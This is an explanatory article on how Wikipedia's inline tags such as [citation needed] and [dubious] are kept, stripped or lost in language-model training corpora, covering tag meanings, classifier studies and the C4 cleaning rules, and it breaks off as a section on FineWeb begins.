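# How "citation needed" and dispute tags in web text affect what language models learn about claims

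## Wikipedia's tags for unsourced and disputed claims

Wikipedia's volunteer editors mark statements that need attention with inline tags, which are short bracketed notes in the text such as [citation needed], [dubious] or [original research?]. Each tag indicates the status of a claim, for instance that it has no source or that editors dispute it.

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on copies of Wikipedia and much other web text. The software that prepares those copies may keep the tags, remove them, or delete the tagged sentences, which partly determines what a model can learn about a doubtful claim. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether the tags teach a model that a claim is unsourced or contested. The evidence comes from related work on text cleaning, source labels in training data, and training on text marked as false.

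### Who adds a tag, and under which policies

The tags are based on three Wikipedia policies. The verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check a statement against a reliable published source. The policy on original research prohibits editors from publishing their own findings or combining several sources into a conclusion that none of them states. The neutrality policy requires articles to represent the significant published views fairly and in proportion.

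The [citation needed] tag is based mainly on Wikipedia's verifiability policy. In *Can machine learning uncover Wikipedia's missing "citation needed" tags?*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) summarise the policy as requiring a source for all quotations and for any material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Editors should remove unsourced material or flag it. Common knowledge, such as the fact that the sky is blue, is exempt.

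Under Wikipedia's "When to cite" page, anyone may challenge unsourced material by tagging it or by opening a discussion on the article's talk page, provided they have some reason to believe it is contentious, false or otherwise inappropriate. The page also says that editors should remove some material without discussion, including unsourced contentious statements about living people, clear cases of original research, and anything ludicrous or damaging to the project. If editors follow this rule, they delete the worst claims instead of tagging them, so a [citation needed] tag typically marks a claim that someone questioned but no one found doubtful enough to delete.

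Wikipedia's "Citation needed" page describes the tag as a request to other editors to find a source. An early copy of the page also advised readers to "exercise extra caution when using the flagged information". The tag has therefore served as both a request and a warning, and a warning gives more reason to doubt the claim than a request for a source does.

### What each tag means

Ando, Sekine and Komachi (2024) found 344 inline cleanup templates on English Wikipedia. They kept about 150 that concern sentence quality for *WikiSQE*, a dataset of tagged sentences from the encyclopedia's edit history. Only a handful of the templates concern whether a claim is supported or true.

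| Words on the page | What the editor means | Doubt about the claim itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [citation needed] | The statement needs a reliable source and has none | Possible, but not implied |
| [failed verification] | The cited source does not support the statement | Possible; the citation is certainly at fault |
| [unreliable source?] | There is a source, but it may not be trustworthy | Indirect |
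| [original research?] | The statement may be an editor's own inference | Indirect |
| [dubious] | The statement looks wrong or unlikely, even if it has a source | Yes |
| [disputed] | Editors disagree about whether the statement is accurate | Yes |
| [neutrality disputed] | The statement may favour one side | About balance more than fact |

In one example from the dataset, an editor put [dubious] after a sentence that classed English as a Romance language because of its Norman French influences. The editor was disputing the claim itself, so adding a citation would not fix the problem. Another editor put [neutrality disputed] after a sentence that praised street basketball for keeping young people away from crime and drugs. The tag [not in citation given], found in older text, means the same as [failed verification] in newer text.

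The tag for original research can apply to a conclusion that an editor draws from two excellent sources if neither source contains it, even if the conclusion is correct. This tag is the easiest to misread. Ando and colleagues describe it as marking a problem with a cited source that no third party has verified, which is not quite what the policy is about.

Editors use other tags to request detail. They add [who?] to a phrase like "many analysts" and [when?] to one like "over the last thirty years". These tags usually appear mid-sentence, right after the vague words, while [citation needed] tends to come at the end of a clause or sentence. [citation needed] is also by far the most common tag, accounting for about 2.4 million of the dataset's 3.4 million sentences.

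A missing source does not make a claim false. The instructions for the tag happen to illustrate this. Wikipedia's "Citation needed" template documentation, in an older copy, attaches the tag to the claim that the film actor Humphrey Bogart won several world snooker championships, which is absurd. A later version attaches it to the claim that Bogart was an avid snooker player, which could well be right. The words in brackets are identical in both cases, and a reader who knew nothing about Bogart could not tell from them which claim was the absurd one. The later version also imagines an editor who accepts that Bogart played snooker and doubts only the word "avid". Placed at the end of the sentence, the ordinary tag does not show where the doubt lies. (A variant of the template lets an editor highlight the exact words, and another option lets the editor type in a reason.)

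The absence of a tag means even less. When Redi and her colleagues wrote in 2019, about 350,000 articles had at least one [citation needed] tag, but by the estimates they quote, one in four articles on English Wikipedia had no references at all. They concluded that many tags were missing. But many sentences need no citation. In *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026) collected sentences from 6,508 of English Wikipedia's "featured" articles, which editors have chosen as its best. About 682,000 of the sentences had a citation and 512,000 did not. Uncited sentences are therefore normal even in the most carefully checked articles, and a tag adds an editor's judgement that the sentence should have had a source.

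A citation also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) found that about 30% of the annotated claims in the body of biographical articles had no support in their publicly accessible sources. The [failed verification] tag is meant for these cases, but an editor has to read the source before adding it, whereas anyone can see that a footnote is missing, so the tags will over-represent faults that are easy to spot.

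### One sentence in wikitext and on the rendered page

A sentence in the *WikiSQE* dataset will serve as an example throughout. It opens with "According to Japanese records" and goes on:

> the term kendo is coined in Japan on August 1, 1919.[citation needed]

Kendo is the Japanese martial art of fencing with bamboo swords. Ando and colleagues call the tag on the kendo claim typical, since editors often ask for documentation when a statement gives a specific date or place. The claim's opening words attribute it to somebody but don't identify any record that a reader could look up, so the sentence sounds sourced when it isn't.

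Every Wikipedia page exists in two forms. Editors write wikitext, a source code with its own markup, and MediaWiki, the software that runs the site, converts it into HTML, which a browser displays as the rendered page. In wikitext a tag is a call to a template, written in double curly brackets. The kendo sentence would end like this, with a month filled in for illustration:

```
August 1, 1919.{{Citation needed|date=June 2012}}
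```

The words a reader sees are not stored in the article. They come from the template's own page, and MediaWiki puts them in when it builds the HTML. Leaving aside some technical details, the result is:

```
August 1, 1919.<sup class="noprint Inline-Template Template-Fact">[<i><a
href="/wiki/Wikipedia:Citation_needed"><span title="This claim needs
references to reliable sources. (June 2012)">citation needed</span></a></i>]</sup>
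```

The outer element makes the tag a superscript. Its class names identify it as an inline template, and one of them, "noprint", keeps it off printed copies. The link leads to the help page about the tag. The "title" text appears only when a reader hovers over the words, and it includes the editor's reason if one was given.

The rendered page and the wikitext therefore hold slightly different information. A program that collects only the visible text of the rendered page gets "1919.[citation needed]" and loses the tag's month and any reason. A program that works from wikitext can extract both, but it must also handle the template call. If it deletes everything in double curly brackets, the sentence ends at "1919." and looks like any other statement of fact.

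A search of wikitext for "citation needed" will miss some of the tags, because editors can also type {{fact}} or {{cn}} to get the same words on the page. Ando and colleagues traced 1,319 older template names to the 153 labels in their dataset. They also found it difficult to convert wikitext to HTML. MediaWiki is the most accurate converter but needs a lot of computing power, and its frequent updates can break the faster third-party tools. They used a ready-made HTML copy of the full edit history up to March 2019, a download of 7 terabytes.

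### Origin and present count

The "citation needed" template existed by June 15, 2005, the date MediaWiki recorded when an editor saved a version of it. Wikipedia's *Citation needed* article gives 2006 as the year of first use, citing a 2022 book by Zachary McDowell and Matthew Vetter, but that is too late. The same sentence credits the template to the editor Ta bu shi da yu, citing the 2005 version. Perhaps 2006 is when the tag became familiar; in its early years editors knew it mainly as {{fact}}.

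The phrase soon spread beyond Wikipedia. A 2007 strip of the web comic *xkcd* shows a protester holding up a "[citation needed]" placard at a politician's speech, and real demonstrators later carried signs with the same words. People also use the phrase in online arguments and jokes to mock a claim they find implausible or, ironically, one that nobody would question. Web text therefore contains the string in at least two roles, and it is an editor's request for a source only on Wikipedia and similar sites.

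Each use of the "citation needed" template places the article in an automatically updated maintenance category for articles with unsourced statements. Citing that category, Baigutanova and colleagues reported more than 550,000 articles in September 2025, the latest count available. English Wikipedia had about seven million articles at the time, so roughly one in thirteen carried the tag. Wikipedia reported a higher figure, more than 604,000 pages, in June 2025, but that figure includes talk pages, drafts and other pages that are not articles.

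The total has grown by more than half since 2019, much faster than the encyclopedia. The increase could equally reflect stricter editors or worse articles. Articles with no sources get a banner at the top instead of an inline tag. Their number, by contrast, fell from a peak of 314,663 in December 2010 to about 39,000, according to The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, which credits organised drives to clear the backlog.

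Inline tags can remain in articles for many years. In March 2026, Wikipedia's backlog page still listed 833 articles with unsourced statements that editors tagged in February 2007. These tags predate modern language models, and every developer who has downloaded a full copy of English Wikipedia has downloaded some of them.

### How a tagged sentence becomes training text

A corpus is a large collection of text that developers assemble for training. Before a model can use it, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The tag after the kendo sentence might become four tokens: an opening bracket, "citation", "needed" and a closing bracket.

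The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which most models learn by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token a little more probable in that context. Nobody marks the text as true or false at this stage, and the procedure rewards good predictions in the same way for a chemistry textbook and a conspiracy forum.

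After pretraining, developers finetune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often questions paired with good answers. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including how readily it expresses uncertainty.

If the kendo sentence goes into pretraining with its tag, the model is trained to predict "1919" after "August 1," and an opening bracket after the full stop. If the cleaning software has removed only the tag, the model is trained on the date in the same way, but the next sentence directly follows the full stop. If the software has removed the whole sentence, the model learns nothing about the date from this page, though the training data may still include the claim from another website that copied the article.

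## Using the tags to train classifiers, 2009 to 2023

Researchers were using Wikipedia's tags to train classifiers, programs that sort sentences into categories, about a decade before large language models became common. Training a classifier takes many labelled examples, which Wikipedia's editors had already supplied for free.

In these studies, the researchers removed the tags before giving the sentences to the classifier. If the classifier can still predict which sentences had a tag, the wording must contain a pattern, and a language model could learn that pattern too.

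### Weasel words and hedges

Wikipedia editors put a weasel tag on "weasel words", phrases such as "some people say" or "it is widely regarded as" that present an opinion without saying whose it is. In *Finding Hedges by Chasing Weasels*, Ganter and Strube (2009) used the tag to train a detector of hedges, meaning wording that weakens a statement. They collected articles containing the tag from several copies of Wikipedia made between 2006 and 2008. Even these articles had only 437 tags in 168,923 sentences.

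Their method assumed that editors put the tag straight after the offending phrase. They took up to five words before each tag and gave every word *w* a score:

```
Score(w) = W(w) / log2 C(w)  +  W(w) / (sum of w's distances from the tag)
```

Here W(w) is the number of times the word appeared in those five-word stretches, and C(w) is the number of times it appeared anywhere. The first term is higher for words that often occur near a tag and lower for words that are common everywhere. The second is 1 for a word that always comes directly before the tag and 1/5 for a word that is always five places away. The classifier added up the scores of the words in a sentence and flagged the sentence if the total passed a threshold.

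Most of the studies in this area report a measure called F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really have the label. Recall is the share of labelled sentences that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, usually multiplied by 100:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Ganter and Strube tested the classifier on 500 sentences, about half of them tagged. It had a precision of 55% and a recall of 98%, for an F1 of 70. This was only slightly better than the 67 a program would score by flagging every sentence, and the classifier flagged about nine in ten. A second version looked for grammatical patterns, such as unnamed groups ("experts"), passives ("it is believed") and adverbs ("probably"). Its F1 was slightly lower, at 68, but it classified about 69% of the sentences correctly, compared with 59% for the first version.

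Ganter and Strube found that many of the untagged sentences the second version ranked highest did contain weasel words, so some of its apparent mistakes were correct. Editors also delete a tag once they have fixed the sentence, so any single copy of Wikipedia contains only a few of the tags that editors have added. They recommended that future researchers use the full edit history.

A year later, *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) described a research competition whose organisers used weasel tags only to find suitable paragraphs, then had linguists label every sentence in them as certain or uncertain. The best entry scored an F1 of 60.2 on the Wikipedia sentences. Labelling every sentence uncertain would have scored about 38, since fewer than a quarter of them were, so the entry had found a real pattern. It still missed almost half of the uncertain sentences.

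On biology papers, the best entry reached 86.4. Farkas and colleagues suggested that hedges in biology follow fairly simple patterns, while weasel words on Wikipedia are more varied. Words like "many" and "probably" are also often justified by their context. The most successful systems on the Wikipedia text ignored word order and classified sentences by the words they contained.

### Predicting which sentences need a citation

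Redi and colleagues' article on missing tags summarised a longer paper, *Citation Needed* (2019), which tried to predict whether a sentence needs a citation and why.

To learn why statements need citations, Redi and colleagues extracted the text of the optional reason field from more than 200,000 [citation needed] tags and had a program group similar entries. The groups were not consistent sets of reasons. Editors had used the field to report broken links and unreliable sources, to record the date, or to give a very general explanation, so the researchers abandoned this approach. The extra information in wikitext is therefore less useful for training than it might seem.

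They built their list of reasons from Wikipedia's own rules instead, together with the answers of 36 editors who had explained their decisions on sample sentences. The list has eight reasons to add a citation:

- direct quotations
- statistics
- surprising or controversial claims
- somebody's opinion
- somebody's private life
- scientific claims
- historical claims
- other

There are five reasons not to add a citation, including that the claim is common knowledge, that it describes the plot of the book or film the article is about, and that its source is given elsewhere in the article.

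Editors then applied the list to sentences from featured articles, with the citation markers hidden. They judged that 255 of 335 sentences needed a citation, and for roughly 80% of those they gave history, quotation or science as the reason. Only one of the eight reasons, the one for surprising or controversial claims, implies doubt about the claim's truth. The editors mostly asked for a source because of the kind of statement it was.

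For the first question, Redi and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word, and also gave it the section in which the sentence appeared. It reached an F1 of 90 on data labelled without using tags. The examples of sentences "needing" a citation were 10,000 already cited sentences from featured articles, and the counterexamples were 10,000 sentences from paragraphs with no citations. The classifier therefore learned to recognise the kind of sentence for which careful editors provide a source, and the claims it flagged were mostly well sourced.

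Much of that accuracy may also have come from the layout of the articles. Editors often leave the opening section uncited because the same facts appear with sources further down. In the featured articles, being in the opening section correlated at −0.62 with needing a citation, while the most strongly correlated single words reached only about 0.11.

Redi and colleagues also built a dataset from real tags, using 26,140 articles that contained at least one [citation needed]. The classifiers did worse on it. The opening section was no longer a useful clue, and the most informative words were "say", "underline", "believe", "disagree" and "claim", mostly verbs for reporting what somebody thinks. Each had a correlation of about 0.05 or less with the tag, so no single word predicts it well, although a combination of words can do better.

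When Baigutanova and colleagues retested the 2019 classifier on English featured articles, its F1 was only 49, and it found 40% of the sentences that had citations. A likely reason is that their counterexamples were harder, because they included every uncited sentence, even those right next to a cited one, where the editor may have meant one footnote to cover both.

The researchers' own finetuned models, tested in ten languages, were correct about 70% of the time. When the model was also given the neighbouring sentences, the section title and the language, its chance of ranking a random cited sentence above a random uncited one rose by 11 percentage points, to 76.5%. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, now uses a compressed version of the model to estimate how well an article is referenced.

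In *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) reached almost 90% accuracy in English with finetuned models of eight billion parameters, small by current standards. They excluded opening sections, but like Redi they took their uncited examples only from paragraphs without citations. One of those examples describes the plot of the film *Avatar*. Plot summaries are easy to tell apart from other prose, which could explain part of the high score.

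The small models did better than two much larger ones that were given only instructions and a few examples. In English, GPT-5.2 scored 82% at best and Gemini 2.5 Flash 81%. Neither is among the strongest models today, but the gap suggests that a general language model had not fully learned Wikipedia's citation habits in training. For smaller Wikipedias, where labelled sentences are scarce, *ALPET* (Halitaj and Zubiaga, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer of them.

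### WikiSQE and its 153 labels

*WikiSQE*, the source of the kendo example, is the broadest test of whether a classifier can predict the tags themselves. Ando and colleagues drew its 3.4 million sentences from the full edit history, as Ganter and Strube had recommended. Very few of the labels cast direct doubt on a claim. For each sentence marked [dubious] or [disputed], 49 were marked [citation needed].

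For each of the 20 most common labels, DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model, was finetuned to separate tagged sentences from an equal number of untagged ones, after the tags and footnote markers were removed. Each test used 500 sentences of each kind. The table shows some of the results.

| Label | Sentences in the dataset | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [citation needed] | 2,373,911 | 70.0 |
| [who?] | 91,924 | 88.7 |
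| [when?] | 72,920 | 87.4 |
| [original research?] | 69,449 | 89.9 |
| [dubious] | 45,920 | 75.6 |
| [not in citation given] | 35,278 | 75.2 |
| [unreliable source?] | 25,369 | 74.1 |
| [neutrality disputed] | 8,465 | 82.7 |
| [disputed] | 2,433 | not tested |

The [citation needed] tag had the lowest score of the 20 tags, though it was still above the 67 that would come from flagging every sentence. The classifier was right on 69.5% of the sentences, compared with 50% for guessing, so the tag is partly predictable from the sentence alone. The [who?] and [when?] tags are easier to predict because the vague words that prompted them, such as "many analysts", are still in the sentence.

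The classifier scored almost 90 on [original research?]. This is odd because, as Ando and colleagues note, the label depends on the cited documents, which the classifier never saw. Perhaps editors add the tag mainly to certain topics or to essay-like prose, and the classifier recognised those. The test may also have been too easy. The researchers removed exact duplicates and chose the test sentences at random, but an edit history contains many slightly different versions of the same sentence, so some test sentences may have had near-copies in the training data. Baigutanova and Quaremba avoided this by keeping all the sentences from an article on the same side of the split.

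A classifier can do fairly well by flagging exact dates, since editors often question them. But it would then flag "August 1, 1919" in the kendo sentence even if the article cited an excellent source for the date. The wording of a sentence gives only indirect evidence of whether the article cites a source or whether one exists elsewhere.

Ando and colleagues also measured perplexity, which indicates how unexpected a text is to a language model. For GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, sentences with disputed claims had an average perplexity of 82, compared with 111 for sentences with problems of grammar or clarity. A doubtful claim can be perfectly ordinary English. (They gave no figure for untagged sentences, so it isn't clear whether the disputed ones were unusual at all.)

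They then showed crowdworkers pairs of sentences, one tagged and one not, and asked which deserved the label. The workers chose correctly 75.5% of the time for [citation needed] but only 65.5% for [dubious]. On the same kind of task, GPT-4, given four examples, scored 67% for [citation needed] and 73% for [dubious]. The finetuned classifier scored 74% on [dubious], so both models did better on that tag than the crowdworkers, who had no training as editors. These comparisons are rough because the crowdworkers were tested on only ten pairs per label.

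### The sentences that editors never tagged

All of these classifiers need examples of sentences without a problem, and researchers usually use sentences without a tag. Many of those have problems that no editor has tagged yet. A hand-check by Quaremba and colleagues gives an idea of how many. They checked about 100 sentences from random English articles, half with citations and half without. Only 14 of the uncited sentences still counted as needing no source after the check, so about seven in ten should have had a citation.

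The correction raised their classifier's measured accuracy from 62.6% to 86.9%. The increase mostly reflects the changed labels, since always answering "needs a citation" would have scored 86% on the corrected set.

Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *WikiContradiction*, described the tags as labels with good precision and low recall: an editor who adds one usually has a good reason, but most problems go unmarked. They were studying a banner for articles that contradict themselves, and 87% of the users who had added it had made more than 1,000 edits. (*WikiContradict*, a later dataset with a similar name, tests how language models answer questions from conflicting passages.)

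One study addressed the problem of untagged examples by comparing each article with a later version of itself, from which editors had removed the banner. Of 2,321 articles with the banner, 1,105 had such a version. The topic is the same in both versions, so a classifier can't succeed by learning which topics attract banners. None of the citation classifiers used this design, which would have helped show whether they detect doubtful claims or only the subjects and phrases that editors tend to question.

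Balanced test sets also hide how rare the tags are. Ando and colleagues state that [citation needed] appears in 0.02% of all sentences. This figure must refer to the whole edit history. English Wikipedia had 350,000 tagged articles in 2019, so if the figure described a single copy of the site, the average article would have about 300 sentences, far more than it does. In a single copy, probably a few sentences in a thousand are tagged.

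Suppose three in a thousand sentences have the tag, and a classifier is right 70% of the time on tagged and untagged sentences alike. Out of 1,000 sentences, it would flag about 300, and two of those would have the tag. Many of the others might deserve one. But because nearly all of the flagged sentences would have no tag, their wording could only slightly raise the probability that a language model trained on the same text gives to a tag.

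## How the first large corpora handled the tags, 2018 to 2020

A language model can learn from a tag only if the tag is still in the text when training starts. Some developers of the early large models downloaded Wikipedia's wikitext and converted it to plain text, while others took rendered Wikipedia pages from a general web archive. Either process would usually remove the [citation needed] tag from the kendo sentence but keep the claim about 1919.

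### Plain text from wikitext dumps

The Wikimedia Foundation has published full copies of Wikipedia's wikitext, known as dumps, since at least 2005. For most of that time it offered no plain-text version for training language software, so research groups cleaned the dumps in many different ways. According to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, anyone preparing a dataset from them has to decide which articles to include and how to clean the markup.

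The cleaning steps determine what happens to the tags. Templates produce an article's fact boxes, navigation menus and warning banners as well as its inline tags, and most of that is clutter in running text. The simplest solution is to delete everything in double curly brackets, which removes the tag from the kendo sentence and leaves only the full stop at the end.

A Wikipedia dump contains a lot of information about sources before it is converted to plain text. *Wikipedia Citations* (2020) used mwparserfromhell, a Python library that parses wikitext, to extract 29,276,667 citations from about 6.1 million articles in the English dump of May 2020. The library can pick out [citation needed] templates just as easily, but by default it leaves templates out when it converts a page to plain text. Another popular converter, WikiExtractor, can either drop templates or try to expand them into the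 words they stand for, depending on its settings.

The converter *wicket 0.1.1*, documented on Docs.rs, has a cleaning pattern that matches templates in double curly brackets, including nested ones. The converter also removes the contents of every "ref" element, where editors put footnotes.

Losing the footnotes matters as much as losing the tags. In wikitext, a sentence with a footnote, one with a [citation needed] tag and one with neither are easy to tell apart. After this kind of cleaning, all three look the same, so a model can't learn from the text which claims had a source or which ones an editor had questioned.

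Deleting every template also damages some sentences, because editors often use templates for ordinary content, such as a distance in both miles and kilometres. In articles on Japanese subjects, a template often contains the subject's name and its Japanese spelling, so deleting it leaves a gap in the opening sentence. Developers therefore have a reason to treat templates more selectively, though it is unrelated to doubtful claims.

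This route is still in use. As of 2026, NVIDIA's *Wikipedia* guide for NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data, describes a process that downloads a dump, splits it into articles, cleans the markup and converts the result to plain text. Each article comes out with its text, title, web address, language and a few identifiers, but no field for the status of its claims. NVIDIA's reference documentation lists steps for links, categories and other markup but doesn't mention templates. One function takes an input called "wikicode", mwparserfromhell's term for a parsed page. Judging by that name, the toolkit probably uses that library and drops the tags with the other templates.

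### The C4 rules

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages. It offers the original HTML and also extracted text with the markup removed, which came to about 20 terabytes a month at the time. Its Wikipedia articles come from the rendered pages, so [citation needed] is already part of the text, and a program that looks for double curly brackets won't find the tag.

Google researchers used the extracted text from April 2019 to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, for training a model called T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) describes both. Most of the extracted text was not usable prose, so the researchers wrote simple rules to remove material such as menus, error messages, repeated boilerplate and program code.

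The cleaning code survives in the revision history of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*, on a site where developers share models and datasets. It goes through each page line by line and applies the main rules in this order:

1. Delete citation markers from the line.
2. Discard the line unless it ends in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark.
3. Discard the line if it has fewer than three words.
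4. Discard the whole page if the line contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".
5. Discard the line if it contains the word "javascript", since many pages carry a notice asking visitors to turn JavaScript on.
6. Discard the whole page if the line contains an opening curly bracket, which usually means program code.
7. Discard the line if it contains a phrase such as "privacy policy" or "terms of use".
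8. Discard the whole page if the line contains a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms.
9. After the last line, discard the page if fewer than five sentences are left.
10. Remove lines that also appear on another page, keeping one copy.
11. Discard the page unless a language detector gives at least a 99% probability that it is in English.

The code has some smaller rules too. For example, it skips pages longer than 190,000 characters and lines that end in an ellipsis.

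Rule 6 removes an entire help page if it explains in a normal sentence how to type {{citation needed}}, because the sentence contains a curly bracket. (If the template stands alone on its line, rule 2 removes the line for ending in a bracket before rule 6 can apply.) C4 will therefore contain few pages that show editors how to write the tag.

Rule 8 probably removes many Wikipedia articles. *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion, so the discarded pages were on average about three times as long as the ones that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, and encyclopedia articles tend to be long. The later version of the paper,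 *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), adds that the list disproportionately removed text from and about minorities.

### Two accounts of the citation rule

The 2020 journal version of *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning* doesn't mention that Raffel and colleagues removed citation markers from C4, so a reader who relied on it would conclude that they did not treat the markers specially. A 2023 revision says that pages scraped from Wikipedia contained citation markers ("[1], [citation needed], etc.") and that the researchers deleted them.

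The code supports the revision on this point. It defines the markers with a regular expression, a formula for matching text:

```
\[\d*\]|\[edit\]|\[citation needed\]
```

The vertical bars separate three alternatives. The first matches square brackets that are empty or contain only digits, such as the footnote marker [1]. The second matches the [edit] link that Wikipedia shows beside section headings. The third matches "[citation needed]" only in lower case, with one space between the words and no space next to the brackets.

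The revision seems to be wrong about two other rules. It gives the minimums as five words per line and three sentences per page, while the 2020 version gives three words and five sentences. Dodge and colleagues report the 2020 numbers, and a copy of the code that a Dutch project adapted and posted on Hugging Face also uses them. Somebody apparently swapped the numbers when revising the paper. Neither version of the paper completely matches the code, so the code is the better guide to the rules.

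This code probably produced the public corpus. The C4 documentation on Hugging Face links to the TensorFlow Datasets program from which the cleaning code was copied, and identifies that program as the one used to build the dataset. The revised paper and the code both document the removal of [citation needed]. The effects on particular sentences described below are inferred from the code, not from a search of the finished corpus.

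### Order of operations

The order of rules 1 and 2 matters. A line that ends in "[citation needed]" ends in a square bracket, which isn't a permitted end mark, so the program would discard the line if it checked the punctuation first. Because it deletes the tag first, the line ends in a full stop and passes.

A line in C4 is usually a paragraph. In the sample record in the C4 documentation, an announcement of a barbecue class, two of the four lines contain more than one sentence. Removing a line that fails the test therefore removes all of its sentences, including those that nobody questioned.

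Suppose the kendo sentence ends a paragraph. The table compares the order in the C4 code with the reverse order for several ways an editor might have tagged the sentence.

| How the paragraph ends on the rendered page | Markers deleted first, as in C4 | Punctuation checked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1919.[citation needed] | Claim stays, tag goes | Whole paragraph goes |
| 1919[citation needed]. | Claim stays, tag goes | Claim stays, tag goes |
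| 1919. [citation needed] | Whole paragraph goes | Whole paragraph goes |
| 1919.[dubious – discuss] | Whole paragraph goes | Whole paragraph goes |
| 1919.[dubious – discuss] and then another sentence | Claim and tag both stay | Claim and tag both stay |

The result in the third row occurs because the program trims spaces from the ends of a line before it deletes the markers, but not afterwards. If there was a space between the full stop and the tag, the line now ends in that space, and the program discards the whole paragraph for lacking an end mark. This shouldn't happen often, because editors normally put the tag directly after the full stop.

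Footnotes are probably the main reason C4 deletes markers before it applies the punctuation test. Most well-sourced paragraphs on Wikipedia end in a footnote marker such as [3]. If the markers were still there, these paragraphs would fail the test and be dropped, while paragraphs without sources would be kept. Deleting the markers first keeps both kinds, but, like template stripping in the dumps, it makes a paragraph that had a footnote after every sentence look no better supported than one that had none.

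The program applies the same pattern to every website, so it also removes the phrase where it was used as a joke. If someone quotes a politician's boast on a blog and adds "[citation needed]" to mock it, C4 keeps only the boast, which then reads as a sincere statement.

### Tags that the pattern misses

The pattern covers only the three markers listed above, although "etc." in the revised paper suggests that C4 removes all markers of this kind. It misses every other inline tag, including [dubious – discuss], [disputed – discuss], [failed verification], [original research?], [unreliable source?] and [who?]. It also misses lettered footnotes such as [a], and it would miss [citation needed] if the text extractor had put a space inside the brackets.

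If one of these other tags ends a paragraph, its closing bracket makes the line fail the punctuation test, which removes the paragraph. Anywhere else, the tag stays in the text along with the claim. Tags such as [who?], which mostly come mid-sentence, should therefore remain more often than tags that tend to follow a full stop.

The pattern catches the most common tag, [citation needed], which is mostly a request for a source. It misses others, including the rarer [dubious] and [disputed], which question the claim itself. A model trained on C4 could therefore learn something from [dubious – discuss] if the tag came before the end of a paragraph, but it would hardly ever encounter [citation needed] in its usual form. Nothing suggests that the researchers intended this. They wanted clean prose and listed the markers they had noticed most.

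For the same reason, C4 accidentally drops some claims that Wikipedia editors have marked as dubious. If a paragraph ends in a sentence tagged [dubious – discuss], C4 leaves out the whole paragraph, so a model trained on C4 isn't trained on that copy of the claim. The rule is not a reliable way to filter out false claims, because it also removes paragraphs that end in a harmless lettered footnote.

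The pattern works even less well in other languages. The Dutch project added two Dutch phrases to the list of unwanted boilerplate but left the citation pattern in English. The most common tag in Dutch is [bron?] ("source?"), Dutch Wikipedia's equivalent of [citation needed]. The adapted program would leave that tag in the middle of a paragraph and discard any paragraph that ended with it, as happens with [dubious – discuss] in English.

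The punctuation rule has also outlasted C4. NVIDIA's 2026 toolkit has a list of permitted end marks that adds the single quotation mark but still has no square bracket. FineWeb's developers left the rule out of their 2024 corpus, though they reused other C4 rules. Any developer who uses a list like NVIDIA's without first deleting the tags will lose paragraphs that end in a tag.

### Copies of the same paragraph

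Many websites copy text from Wikipedia, and rule 10 determines which copies stay. Its code compares whole lines, ignoring capitalization, although Raffel and colleagues describe the rule as removing repeated spans of three sentences. When a line repeats, the code keeps the copy from one web page, which it selects by a calculation on the page's address. The choice is therefore effectively arbitrary and doesn't favor the original site.

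By this stage the program has already deleted the [citation needed] tags. If another website copied the kendo paragraph without its tag, the two versions are now identical and only one stays. It makes no difference which, because neither has the tag. A paragraph with [dubious – discuss] in the middle is different from an untagged copy, so both stay, and the corpus contains the claim once with a warning and once without. (Programs that remove near-duplicates, which became common in later corpora, could treat the two as the same text.)

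Developers could also skip the cleaning. The pipeline code on Hugging Face has a setting that turns off the line rules and duplicate removal. The uncleaned English version, which is also available for download, contains 1.4 trillion tokens, about nine times as many as C4. It should still contain all the tags, mixed in with the menus and error messages that the rules were meant to remove.

### Wikipedia's share of C4

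Wikipedia can only be a small part of C4, which has about 365 million pages. English Wikipedia had about 6.1 million articles in May 2020, so one page for every article would make up 1.7% of the corpus. The true share is probably lower, because a monthly crawl doesn't reach every article and the cleaning rules discard some of those it does. Copies on other websites would raise the amount of Wikipedia text somewhat.

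The tagged articles are a much smaller part still. Roughly 350,000 articles had a [citation needed] tag in 2019. Even if all of them had made it into C4, they would account for only about one page in a thousand, and most of their sentences had no tag. So [citation needed] would have been a rare string in the corpus even if the researchers had left it in place.

Wikipedia usually has more influence on a model than its share of a web crawl suggests, because many developers add a full dump to their web text and train on it more than once. The same article can then appear in both sources. If a sentence in the middle of a paragraph was marked [dubious – discuss], the C4 copy still has the tag, but the dump copy has lost it along with the other templates. The model then trains on the claim once with the warning, and without it as many times as the developer repeats the dump.

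## Filtering, deduplication and newer Wikipedia releases, 2021 to 2026

C4 came from one monthly crawl, and its code removed duplicates by comparing whole lines. Later developers combined dozens of crawls, extracted the text from the HTML themselves and looked for near-duplicate pages. FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, is one of the best documented of these corpora. It contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, roughly ninety times as much text as C4.

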